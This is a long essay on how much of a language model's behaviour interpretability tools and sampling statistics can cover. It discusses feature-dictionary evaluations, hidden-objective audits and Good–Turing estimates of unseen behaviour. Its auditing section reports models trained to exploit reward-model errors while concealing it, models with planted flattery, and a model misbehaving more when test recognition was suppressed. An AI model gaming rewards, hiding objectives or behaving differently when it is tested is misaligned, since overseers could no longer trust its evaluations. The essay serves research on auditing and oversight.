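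The model is far too small to store a separate response for each context. Its nine billion parameters, at 16 bits each, contain about 1.4 × 10^11 bits, or 18 gigabytes. Storing one yes-or-no response for each context would take about 10^5538 bits.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) makes the point more precise with a theorem. If a fixed architecture can compute any function in a family of F functions, given the right parameters, then almost all of those functions require at least log₂ F bits of parameters. The proof is a counting argument. If shorter parameter strings were usually enough, one could use them to compress messages that can't be compressed.

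If the model either complies or refuses in each of n contexts, there are 2^n possible patterns of response. For each pattern to have a parameter setting that produces it, the parameters must hold at least n bits, so n can be at most about 144 billion. With more contexts than that, this architecture cannot produce every pattern. So the model must follow far fewer independent rules than there are contexts.

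This defeats the argument from the number of contexts, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a useful map. Reading 144 billion bits at one per second would take over 4,500 years. Even a short description can be unhelpful. For example, an encryption program fits in a few kilobytes, but nobody knows a practical way to predict its output without running it.

There is no obvious reason why training on text would produce rules as opaque as a cipher. But when Turner and colleagues rewrote the tiny model's 2.9 million parameters in terms of tokens and latents, they got 331 million virtual weights, so a more readable description can be much longer than the original. How long a description must be also depends on its purpose. Someone who only wants to know how often a model helps with forgery can ignore most of what the model does.

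### Representing features and computing them

A model's finite size also limits how many features it can have, and the limit depends on whether the model only has to represent the features or also compute them. As long as only a few features are active at once, the number a layer with n neurons can represent grows exponentially with n, because an n-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. Adler and Shavit asked how many new features a network can compute.

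In their main problem, the inputs are features that are on or off, and each output is the AND of two inputs. For example, "forged" AND "prescription" should be on only when both inputs are on. Each version of the problem specifies which m pairs to combine and the order of the results. The same architecture must be able to solve every version with the right parameters.

The m results can appear in m! orders, and each order is a different function, so for almost all orders the network needs at least log₂(m!) bits of parameters. For a million ANDs, this is about 18 million bits, or 1.2 million parameters at 16 bits each. If the network may make mistakes on a fixed fraction (less than half) of the test inputs, the requirement falls by a constant factor but still grows as m log m.

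For networks with a fixed number of layers, square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per parameter, n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Doubling the width roughly quadruples this limit, while it squares the number of features the layer could represent.

Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to this limit when at most two inputs are active. For inputs that feed into few outputs, they assign each AND a random set of neurons. Each of its two inputs adds 1 to those neurons, and a bias of −1 followed by a ReLU leaves a positive value only if both inputs are active. The sets overlap, which creates some noise that the network can remove by averaging over each set and applying a threshold. Later work found the same technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

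Adler and Shavit conclude that parameter count is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes, which goes further than their proof. Shi and colleagues point out that the limit applies to an architecture that must handle a family of tasks, and that a single specialised function can need far fewer parameters. Adler and Shavit suggest extending the result to language models by showing that differently shuffled training texts produce different models, but they don't attempt a proof.

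A function can need few parameters if its features follow a simple pattern. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a network that computes the AND of every pair of inputs and has many more outputs than neurons. With 1,000 inputs, it has 499,500 outputs. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because "every pair" is one fixed task and the parameters don't have to specify which pairs to combine. But the design isn't practical. Shi and colleagues note that when the inputs are uncompressed, the network's width grows as the eighth power of log d, where d is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that factor alone is about 25 billion.

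Hänni and colleagues also proved that randomly initialised networks are very likely to make these ANDs readable. Such a network hasn't learned to use any of them. So a complete list of the features readable from a layer could include a vast number that don't affect the model's behaviour. The rules that do affect it must fit in the parameters.

### Skills with a power-law distribution

Some rules may matter much more often than others. In 2023, Eric Michaud and three co-authors proposed that neural networks learn discrete skills, which they called quanta, roughly in order of how often each skill helps predict the training data. They assumed that these frequencies follow a power law, which would help explain why loss falls as a power law as models grow. Michaud and colleagues note that their model of dictionary size has the same form, with features in place of skills.

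If this is right, a map might cover most ordinary use with a manageable number of skills. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). Then covering 99% of use takes about 6,000 skills if α = 0.5, about 440,000 if α = 0.34, and about 10^28 if α = 0.07. Michaud and colleagues consider all three values for features, but nobody has established which of them, if any, is right for skills.

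The last number is far more than 1.4 × 10^11 bits could store. If α were that low, the model could have learned only the most common skills and would have to use those everywhere else. It would still have a finite number of skills, even though many more would help it predict text.

Using this hypothesis to plan a map has two problems. First, skills are as hard to count as features, because one can describe the same ability as one skill or several. Second, the frequencies measure how useful each skill is for predicting text, which has little to do with how dangerous the skill is. A map that covers 99% of ordinary use could easily leave out how the model responds to someone building a weapon.

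### Contexts too rare to appear in a sample

A model can have fewer rules than contexts and still have rules that no sample reveals. Consider a feature that fires on average once per billion tokens. If its occurrences are independent, the probability that it is absent from a sample of 500 million tokens is

(1 − 10^(−9))^500,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

An SAE trained on that sample would probably never receive an example of the feature. Training on the same tokens repeatedly wouldn't help.

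Occurrences usually aren't independent, because a document about an obscure subject mentions it repeatedly. If the feature fires about 20 times in every document where it appears, the sample contains only 0.025 such documents on average, and the probability of missing the feature rises to about 0.98. Even with the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their largest GPT-4 dictionary, the probability of missing it would be about 0.14. A secret phrase that someone has trained the model to respond to might never appear in ordinary text.

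We can still use a sample to estimate the missing mass (the probability that the next case is of a type not yet seen), but we can't use it to tell what the model would do in such a case.

Little research has directly tested how dictionaries perform outside their training data. The cases in earlier sections are discouraging: the missing latents for a chat model's refusals, the violations Dorrell found on code and foreign-language text, and the error nodes on scrambled words. But these cases involve different methods and models, so they don't show how quickly performance declines as text becomes less like the training data.

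Researchers can at least recognize an unfamiliar context when its reconstruction error is large. But when familiar features occur in a new combination, the error may be small because each feature has a good latent, even though the sample contains no example of what the features do together. Turner and colleagues recall that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together. These may be interference weights, but they could still affect the output in the first context that activates both features.

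Such gaps are unavoidable for rules that depend on several features. A dictionary with a million latents has about 1.7 × 10^17 possible combinations of three. If 50 latents are active on each token, each token has 19,600 of these combinations. Even if none repeated, 500 million tokens would cover only 9.8 × 10^12 combinations, fewer than one in 17,000 of those possible.

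## Coverage tested where the answer is known

Researchers normally have no complete list of a model's features to compare a dictionary with, so some have tested dictionaries in cases where they know at least part of the answer. They have used models that play board games, artificial activations built from known directions, a circuit that earlier work had mapped, concepts with labelled examples, and models deliberately trained to behave in a particular way. The results range from almost complete recovery to almost none.

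### Chess and Othello

Listing the piece on each square completely describes a chess position. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used this to test dictionaries on a small transformer trained on 16 million human games. The model receives only a list of moves, yet it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, so it presumably keeps track of the board. A second model learned Othello from 20 million randomly generated games.

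The researchers listed 768 properties of a chess position, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. They listed 128 for Othello. They trained hundreds of SAEs on each model's residual stream after the sixth of its eight layers and scored them in two ways.

To measure coverage, the researchers found the single latent that best predicts each property, computed its F1 score, and averaged the scores over all properties. Board reconstruction allows several latents per property. A latent counted as a detector for a piece if it was right about that piece at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games. The researchers then used the detectors to reconstruct the positions in 1,000 other games.

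| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

These are the best scores for each method, so a typical SAE did worse. The low scores on the untrained models show that the dictionaries mostly detect something learned in training. The linear probes, which had labelled examples of every property, show that almost all of the board is readable from the activations.

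A coverage of 0.48 is an average F1 score, so it doesn't show what share of the properties the dictionary found. It could result if each property had a latent that is always right when it fires but fires on only 32% of the positions where the property holds, or if about half of the properties had a perfect latent and the others had none. The reconstruction score of 0.85 suggests the first, because the dictionary could hardly rebuild most of the board if half of the pieces had no detectors. Much of the information seems to be in the dictionary but spread over latents that each respond to a piece only in certain positions, as one would expect from feature splitting and absorption.

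SAEs with 8,192 latents had better coverage than SAEs with 4,096, although both sizes looked equally good on the usual scores, L0 and loss recovered.

A low score can also reflect a limitation of the model rather than the dictionary. Shi and colleagues point out that linear probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategic concepts in the chess study, and the dictionaries did worst on the same ones. The model may represent these concepts poorly. Superficial clues can also inflate a score. Board reconstruction was still 0.52 at the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, because many pieces stay on their starting squares. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded those squares. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent check in the language-model benchmarks they reviewed.

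The chess result may not apply to language models. People chose the properties on the list, and *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* objects that such concepts may not match the ones the model computes with. Board-game activations may also be less sparse than language-model activations. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionaries for an Othello model used far more latents at a time than dictionaries for language models. In the late MLPs, the number of active latents (L0) was close to 128, the model's dimension. SAEs rely on sparsity, so they might do better on ordinary text. But ordinary text involves far more features than a 64-square board, and nobody can list them.

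### Synthetic activations

Researchers can choose every feature when they make the activations artificially. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features, and made each activation by adding up a few of them. In the simplest version, all the features were equally common and about 20 were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the number active at a time.

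A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 0.67 of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about as much variance and also recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

BatchTopK is very similar to TopK but keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch, so some activations get more latents than others. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. The features were recoverable from these data, but three of the four methods found other directions that reconstruct the activations fairly well.

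Interference may help explain why they did. If 20 features are each active with a strength of about 1, an absent feature's direction typically has a dot product of about 0.45 with the activation, positive or negative. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features will have a dot product above 1, the value expected for an active feature. So even an SAE with all the right directions could make many of the encoding mistakes described earlier.

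The test is probably harder than real activations in one respect, because it has more active features per dimension. It has one for every five dimensions, while the SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B have one active latent for every 7 to 29. But the test's features are independent of one another and have no hierarchy, which makes it easier.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four methods explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

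These low percentages look less bad if one counts how often each feature occurs. With the frequencies the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. A dictionary can therefore miss most features but still represent most of what is active on a typical input. That may be enough for summarising ordinary text, but someone looking for a rare danger would care about how many features are missing. In the simplest version, where all features were equally common, counting occurrences makes no difference, and the three unsuccessful methods missed nearly everything by either measure.

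Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four methods on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's (2026) collection of artificial data with correlated features. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents and a JumpReLU SAE with 100 both explained about 0.89 of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.50 for JumpReLU. So two SAEs can reconstruct realistically structured data about equally well and still differ in how well they recover its features.

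The evidence doesn't yet support recommending TopK to everyone. Its advantage didn't appear in the tests on Gemma described below, and TopK dictionaries were the least consistent across seeds in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison.

A dictionary can reconstruct its input almost perfectly without recovering any of the true features. Tang and colleagues show an example with four known features in which the loss is close to zero but none of the learned directions matches a true one. The encoder's directions are wrong, and the decoder's are rotated to compensate. When a dictionary has more latents than there are features, many such solutions have zero loss.

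The percentage of features recovered also depends on the similarity threshold. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) trained small dictionaries with three different seeds on artificial data. At a commonly used threshold, about 55% of the features counted as recovered with some seeds but not with others, but the average similarity between features and their closest latents changed by at most 0.0054. So dictionaries can have nearly the same average score and still differ a lot in which features they contain. AI agents drafted most of the preprint, and nobody else appears to have repeated the experiment.

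### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows a language model's true features, but researchers can test how well a dictionary scores without learning any. In the experiment mentioned in the first section, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared each one with three restricted versions. One kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder directions fixed at random values. A third, "soft-frozen" version could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

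The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The probing score is how accurately the single best latent identifies a concept, such as the topic of a news article, where guessing would give 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can change one fact, such as Paris being in France rather than Japan, without changing others, such as the language Parisians speak.

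| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE's latents were also almost as easy to describe as the fully trained SAE's. A language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. Its predictions were right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% for the fully trained one.

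The probing test picks the direction that best matches a given concept, and among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match fairly well by chance.

"Soft-frozen" latents can also still move a good deal. A latent can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore turn every latent a good part of the way towards a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but it could still reach 0.6, which may be enough for a decent score. When they raised the minimum similarity with the starting point to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.69, probing to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. Even then, a latent can have a similarity of 0.31 with a real feature.

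The versions with fully frozen parts are a cleaner control, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. As Shi and colleagues note, they still have trained parts, so they don't show how a completely random dictionary would score. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs had significantly better explained variance in all 30 comparisons with restricted versions, but significantly better probing scores in only 21 and editing scores in only 20. Outside layer 12 of Gemma, every editing score was close to 0.5, including those of the fully trained SAEs, so the editing results there are not very informative.

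Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE train the same controls. Some of the scores are so close that skipping these controls would be hard to justify.

### Editing a known circuit

One test does separate trained dictionaries from random ones. It uses the sentences about Anna and Tom from the section on feature splitting. GPT-2 small completes these sentences with the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues (2022) had already found the attention heads responsible and roughly what each group does.

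*Towards Principled Evaluations* describes each relevant activation with three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which comes first. The researchers built a reference dictionary from labelled sentences. For example, the entry for "Anna appears once" is the average activation over such sentences minus the average over all sentences. Replacing this entry with the one for "Mary" should make the model behave as if the sentence had mentioned Mary instead.

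They then tried to make the same change with an SAE by removing a few of its active latents and adding a few from the sentence about Mary. They compared the result with the effect of inserting the true activation from that sentence. This tests whether the SAE offers control as precise as the reference dictionary's, even if its entries differ. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs with decoders frozen at random values did much worse on this test than trained SAEs.

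In *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) searched more carefully for good SAEs and found some trained ones that nearly matched the reference dictionary while exchanging only two latents. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, did much better than ordinary SAEs, and TopK SAEs generally did better still.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers trained these SAEs on 20,000 sentences of the same type as the test sentences, so the dictionaries had very little else to represent. Results were noticeably worse when the researchers chose latents by their apparent meaning instead of by which combination came closest to the desired activation. An SAE can therefore contain the information needed for an edit even if a person can't find it by reading the labels. The method also requires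 someone to work out first which attributes matter, which took considerable effort even for this narrow task.

### Named concepts

In many practical applications, people already know which concept they want to detect and can collect examples of it. They can then train a simple probe on the full activations, which provides a baseline for judging a dictionary.

Feature dictionaries have so far usually done worse than simpler methods in these tests. Shi and colleagues summarise two comparisons from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes under four conditions where a dictionary might be expected to help: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. In all four, probes on SAE latents did worse on average than logistic regression on the activations, although they did better on some individual datasets. Wu and colleagues compared ways of detecting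 concepts and steering a model's output, and found that SAEs weren't competitive with simpler methods, including prompting.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got a similar result in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests that weren't in their training data. Probes that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data well. Probes that used about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probes on the unfamiliar requests. Training SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

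In one control that bears directly on coverage, they trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes also did worse on unfamiliar requests. Splitting or a poor choice of latents can't explain this, because the probes could use every direction in the reconstruction, so some information about harmful intent must have been in the reconstruction error. The same comparison would work for any concept with labelled examples, and it is a more direct measure of the loss of information people care about than the fraction of variance unexplained.

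Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply to such results in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe can only find concepts that someone has labelled, whereas an SAE needs no labels and can suggest concepts that nobody had in mind, such as an unexpected property of headlines that attract many readers. Once someone notices such a concept, they can collect examples and train a probe for it.

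This is a good reply to the claim that SAEs are useless, and it fits the original hope of catching dangers nobody had thought of. But it makes coverage harder to assess, because researchers can count the concepts a dictionary missed only if they already know what those concepts are. This was possible in the chess experiment, where the SAEs were trained without labels but the researchers had them. The dictionaries captured much of the board, but some pieces had no reliable latent. A method that works this well could be very useful for generating hypotheses, but a concept's absence from its output would be weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

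### Planted behaviours

The tests so far concern features. Researchers can test whether a method finds dispositions by training a model to have one and asking other people to discover it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, a document might describe reward models giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit many of these errors and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited some errors that appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

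Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to get the model to reveal it. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

The experiment shows that people can find a hidden objective with these tools, but not how much the SAEs contributed. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. In most realistic cases, no such documents would exist. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate a success rate.

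*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its behaviour. The benchmark compares how often an AI agent uncovers these behaviours with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only generate a wide variety of prompts and collect the answers. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the agent, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of the evidence they produced.

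Instead of using a dictionary, *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The paper tested this method partly on models with planted secrets, and it was the best method on three of the four tasks. An activation oracle isn't limited to a fixed list of latents, but it can make mistakes or invent plausible answers. It also answers only the questions people ask, so it provides no list from which to calculate coverage.

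These success rates may not carry over to behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training. A planted behaviour usually comes from a short period of training on a narrow topic, which can leave unusually clear traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the difference between a model's activations before and after such training revealed the training topic, even on unrelated text. The traces weakened when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. *AuditBench* also found that ease of discovery depended heavily on the training method, with behaviours taught through invented documents easier to discover than those taught through example conversations.

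Auditors in these experiments also know that there is something to find, so they can keep looking until they find it and discard explanations that seem too innocent. Someone auditing a new model doesn't know whether to continue after a week without results. On the other hand, researchers often train planted behaviours to resist discovery, and accidental behaviours may be less well hidden. The success rates could therefore be higher or lower than they would be for accidental behaviours. They are more useful for comparing tools on the same models than for estimating what share of a new model's problems an audit would catch.

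AI companies have begun to use interpretability in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations connected with recognising a test and found that the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, also describes investigations of the model's internal state. Such work can show that a good test result depends partly on the model recognising the test. The researchers start from a concept they already suspect or an incident they have already seen, so this work can confirm or explain a problem but gives no estimate of how many others there are.

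## Estimating the behaviour that no sample has shown

Researchers can use a sample of a model's behaviour to estimate how much the sample has missed, even without a complete list to check it against. Suppose they record what a model does in 10,000 contexts and sort the responses into types of behaviour, such as refusing and suggesting a helpline, or editing a test so that faulty code passes. If almost every type has appeared dozens of times, the next few contexts will probably show no new ones. But many types are probably still missing if hundreds have appeared only once. Statisticians have made this reasoning precise, but it depends on conditions that are hard to meet for language models.

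### Counting the types that appear once

The missing mass is the probability that the next context will bring out a type of behaviour not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / N

where N is the number of contexts in the sample and f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his wartime work with Alan Turing on code-breaking at Bletchley Park.

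If we remove one context from the sample, its type will be missing from the rest only if that type appeared once in the whole sample. So f₁/N is the fraction of contexts whose type would have been new to the rest of the sample, and the next context's type should be new about as often.

The algebra is short. If type i has probability pᵢ, the chance that N contexts all miss it and the next one shows it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N. The sum of this over all types is the expected missing mass after N contexts. In a sample of N + 1 contexts, type i appears exactly once with probability (N + 1)pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N, because its one appearance can come at any of N + 1 places. Therefore

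expected missing mass after N contexts = (expected f₁ in N + 1 contexts) / (N + 1)

*Forking* (2026) applies this identity to the possible continuations of a fixed text. Researchers who have only N contexts use f₁/N, which on average overestimates the missing mass by at most 1/N.

Anne Chao's lower bound (1984) concerns the number of unseen types. If f₂ is the number of types that appear exactly twice, then

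unseen types ≥ f₁² / (2f₂), approximately

Suppose that all the rare types are equally common, and that each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size. By the Poisson distribution, the expected numbers of types that appear zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The ratio 2f₂/f₁ therefore gives λ, and dividing f₁ by λ gives the number of unseen types. In reality, some rare types are more common than others. The types that appear twice are mostly the more common ones, so this calculation overestimates λ for the unseen types and underestimates how many there are.

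### An example with 10,000 contexts

Suppose 400 types appear once in the 10,000 contexts and 100 types appear twice. The missing mass is about 400/10,000, or 4%, so about four of the next hundred contexts should show a new type. Chao's lower bound on the number of unseen types is 400²/(2 × 100), or about 800.

The true number of unseen types could be close to 800. If there were about 1,300 rare types, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, the sample would contain about 400 of them once and 100 twice, and would miss 800. But the number could be far higher. If there were 700,000 types, each with a probability of 1 in 20 million, and about 700 more, each with a probability of 4 in 10,000, the sample would still contain about 400 types once and 100 twice, with a missing mass of 4%, but would miss nearly 700,000. The sample would look about the same in both cases, so it gives a usable estimate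 of how often new behaviour will appear but barely narrows down how many kinds there are.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, state a guarantee for the Good–Turing estimate, which they derive from work by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true missing mass by no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

At 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), the margin with 10,000 contexts is about 5 percentage points, so the guarantee only shows that the missing mass is below about 9%. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about a million contexts.

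This guarantee holds for every distribution of types, but the typical error is much smaller. If the draws are independent, the standard error is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/N, which is a quarter of a percentage point in the example. An approximate 95% interval therefore runs from 3.5% to 4.5%.

Even a very small missing mass can matter because people use these models so heavily. If the missing mass were one in a million, a service handling a billion requests a day would receive about a thousand a day that bring out an unseen type of behaviour.

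How quickly further sampling would reveal new types of behaviour depends on how many very rare types there are. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that within one field of application, the number of recurring types of model failure grows only logarithmically with the number of failures observed. Each tenfold increase in observed failures would then add the same number of new types. But if the frequencies of types follow a power law, discovery continues much longer. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard show in *NOVA* (2026) that if the k-th most common type has a frequency proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1, finding D types takes a number of samples proportional to D^α. With α = 2, finding ten times as many types would take a hundred times as many samples.

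One could easily check which description fits a given model by counting the types in larger and larger parts of a set of failures. *The Architecture of Errors* acknowledges that this test is still missing.

### Draws from the contexts that matter

The estimate assumes that the contexts are independent draws, but contexts from logs of real conversations are far from independent. Suppose the 10,000 contexts are the turns of 500 conversations with 20 turns each, and each conversation shows a different type of behaviour in all 20 turns. No type appears exactly once, so the estimate of the missing mass is zero. If the researchers count each conversation as one draw, all 500 types appear once and the estimate is 100%. This fixes the example, but separate conversations aren't independent either, because users copy prompts from one another and developers send thousands of requests from the same template.

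The contexts must also come from the distribution of interest, which is usually future use. Sampling at random from all possible inputs doesn't help, since nearly all of them are gibberish. Logs of past use are more relevant, but use changes when a company finds new customers or connects the model to new tools. Attackers can also change it quickly. A prompt that ordinary users would type less than once in a billion requests may have no measurable effect on the missing mass, but somebody who discovers it can post it online, and thousands of people can send it the next day.

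An automated search for bad behaviour can also miss some of it if the search learns from its own successes. Avestimehr and colleagues study AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, keep the ones that pass a check, and train on those. They prove that in a simple model of this loop, the system can settle on variations of its early finds and never produce other discoveries that it could have reached at the start.

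A red team (people or programs that try to make a model misbehave) can fall into the same pattern. By the last round, it might produce a thousand versions of three successful attacks. Hardly any type would appear only once, so the Good–Turing estimate would be close to zero even if families of attacks remained undiscovered. The estimate would be right about the red team's next attempt, which isn't what researchers want to know. In Avestimehr and colleagues' model, tying each round to a fixed starting distribution keeps the search from narrowing indefinitely. Researchers can also base the estimate on a separate random sample and use the red team only to find examples.

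### When two behaviours are the same type

The correct value for the missing mass depends on what counts as a type of behaviour. Ecologists can usually agree on whether two beetles belong to the same species, but behaviour has no comparable standard, just as features have no method-independent units. If the only types are "complies" and "refuses", researchers will soon have seen both many times, and the missing mass will be zero. If any difference in wording makes a new type, almost every long response will be unique, and the missing mass will be close to 100%.

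The rule also has to give the same answer each time. Suppose a language model does the sorting, and in 1% of the 10,000 contexts it gives a new label to a behaviour that already has one. This can add 100 types that appear once, which would raise the estimated missing mass from 4% to 5% and Chao's bound from 800 to 1,250, although the model under study has done nothing new. The sorting model can also make the opposite error and hide new behaviour by giving it an old label.

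An application from 2026 shows how much depends on the choice of types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, generalise the missing mass to

B(τ) = the total probability of all states with fewer than τ examples in the sample

With τ = 1, the blind-spot mass is the missing mass. A larger τ also includes states with too few examples for a model to learn from. Pal and colleagues applied the measure to motion sensors worn on the body and to hospital records, but not to a language model. In a public set of sensor data from two people, they divided 14 activities into 44 and then 78 states, using the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the data were the same.

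When they divided their own sensor data still more finely, 95% of the mass lay in states with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code, and concluded that such gaps are a general property of deployed machine learning. This conclusion is much too strong, because splitting states can never lower the figure and they chose how finely to split them. The close agreement between two unrelated datasets is therefore weak evidence of a general law.

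The reported figures are also not Good–Turing estimates, despite the paper's subtitle. Pal and colleagues set each state's probability equal to its share of the sample, which gives every unseen state zero probability. Calculated this way, B(1) is always zero. The 95% therefore measures only how thinly the sampled cases were spread over the states that appeared.

They also use blind-spot mass to split a model's accuracy into two parts:

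accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-sampled states + B × accuracy in the others

We can treat this as the ceiling on accuracy they describe only if we know that the model does badly in the poorly sampled states. A model that has learned a general rule, such as how to add, can be right in states it has never seen, but it can't work out a missing birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that a well-calibrated language model trained only to predict text should be wrong about at least roughly the share of such facts that appear once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, they expect it to invent at least 20% of birthdays. So the harm from unseen cases depends on whether the model's learned rules work for them, which we can't tell by counting types.

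### Probability without severity

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't account for severity, so an odd choice of bullet point has the same weight as a leaked medical record. The estimate would be the same whether the missing 4% in the example consisted entirely of harmless quirks or included one response in 100,000 that helps somebody make a weapon.

Pal and colleagues propose multiplying each state's probability by a weight for how much harm an error there would do. In their illustration, a fall has a weight of 1 and walking has a weight of 0.2. This works for listed states, but nobody can assign a weight to a type of behaviour that nobody has seen. Giving every unseen type the weight of the worst imaginable outcome would produce a valid upper bound on the expected harm, but almost any audit would then look alarming.

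In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how good a prompt for a given task could become. Of the 2026 work, this comes closest to estimating the value of a language model's unseen types. They broke prompts into "units", the shortest pieces of text that reliably improve a model's performance, such as an instruction to leave out filler words. They collected units from the web, from a language model's suggestions and from an existing program for improving prompts. Then they used a version of Chao's formula to estimate how many units they hadn't found, and extended a curve of performance against the number of units to guess how much the rest would add.

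When Spangher and colleagues tested this method on the earlier parts of their own searches, it predicted performance eight units ahead with a median error of about 0.02. This check is stronger evidence than a theoretical argument that the method should work. However, the method assumes that how easy a unit is to find is related to its value, and they acknowledge that an unseen unit could have an unexpectedly large effect. They tried to estimate the probability of such extreme values directly, but the fit failed.

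The estimates' other limits match the problems above. Each source delivers its units in a batch, so the draws aren't fully independent. The estimates cover only the units these three sources would eventually produce, and they leave out changes that can't be split into units, such as a change of tone. "Missing mass" here means the number of units not yet found, though the term usually means a probability. Above all, the method estimates which instructions would improve a model's performance on a chosen task, not the range of what the model might do.

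### Rare outputs that somebody has named

If researchers can say which behaviour worries them, they can estimate its probability without waiting for it to happen. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The behaviour was always the model giving a particular token as its top prediction. They ran each model on over four billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and then allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

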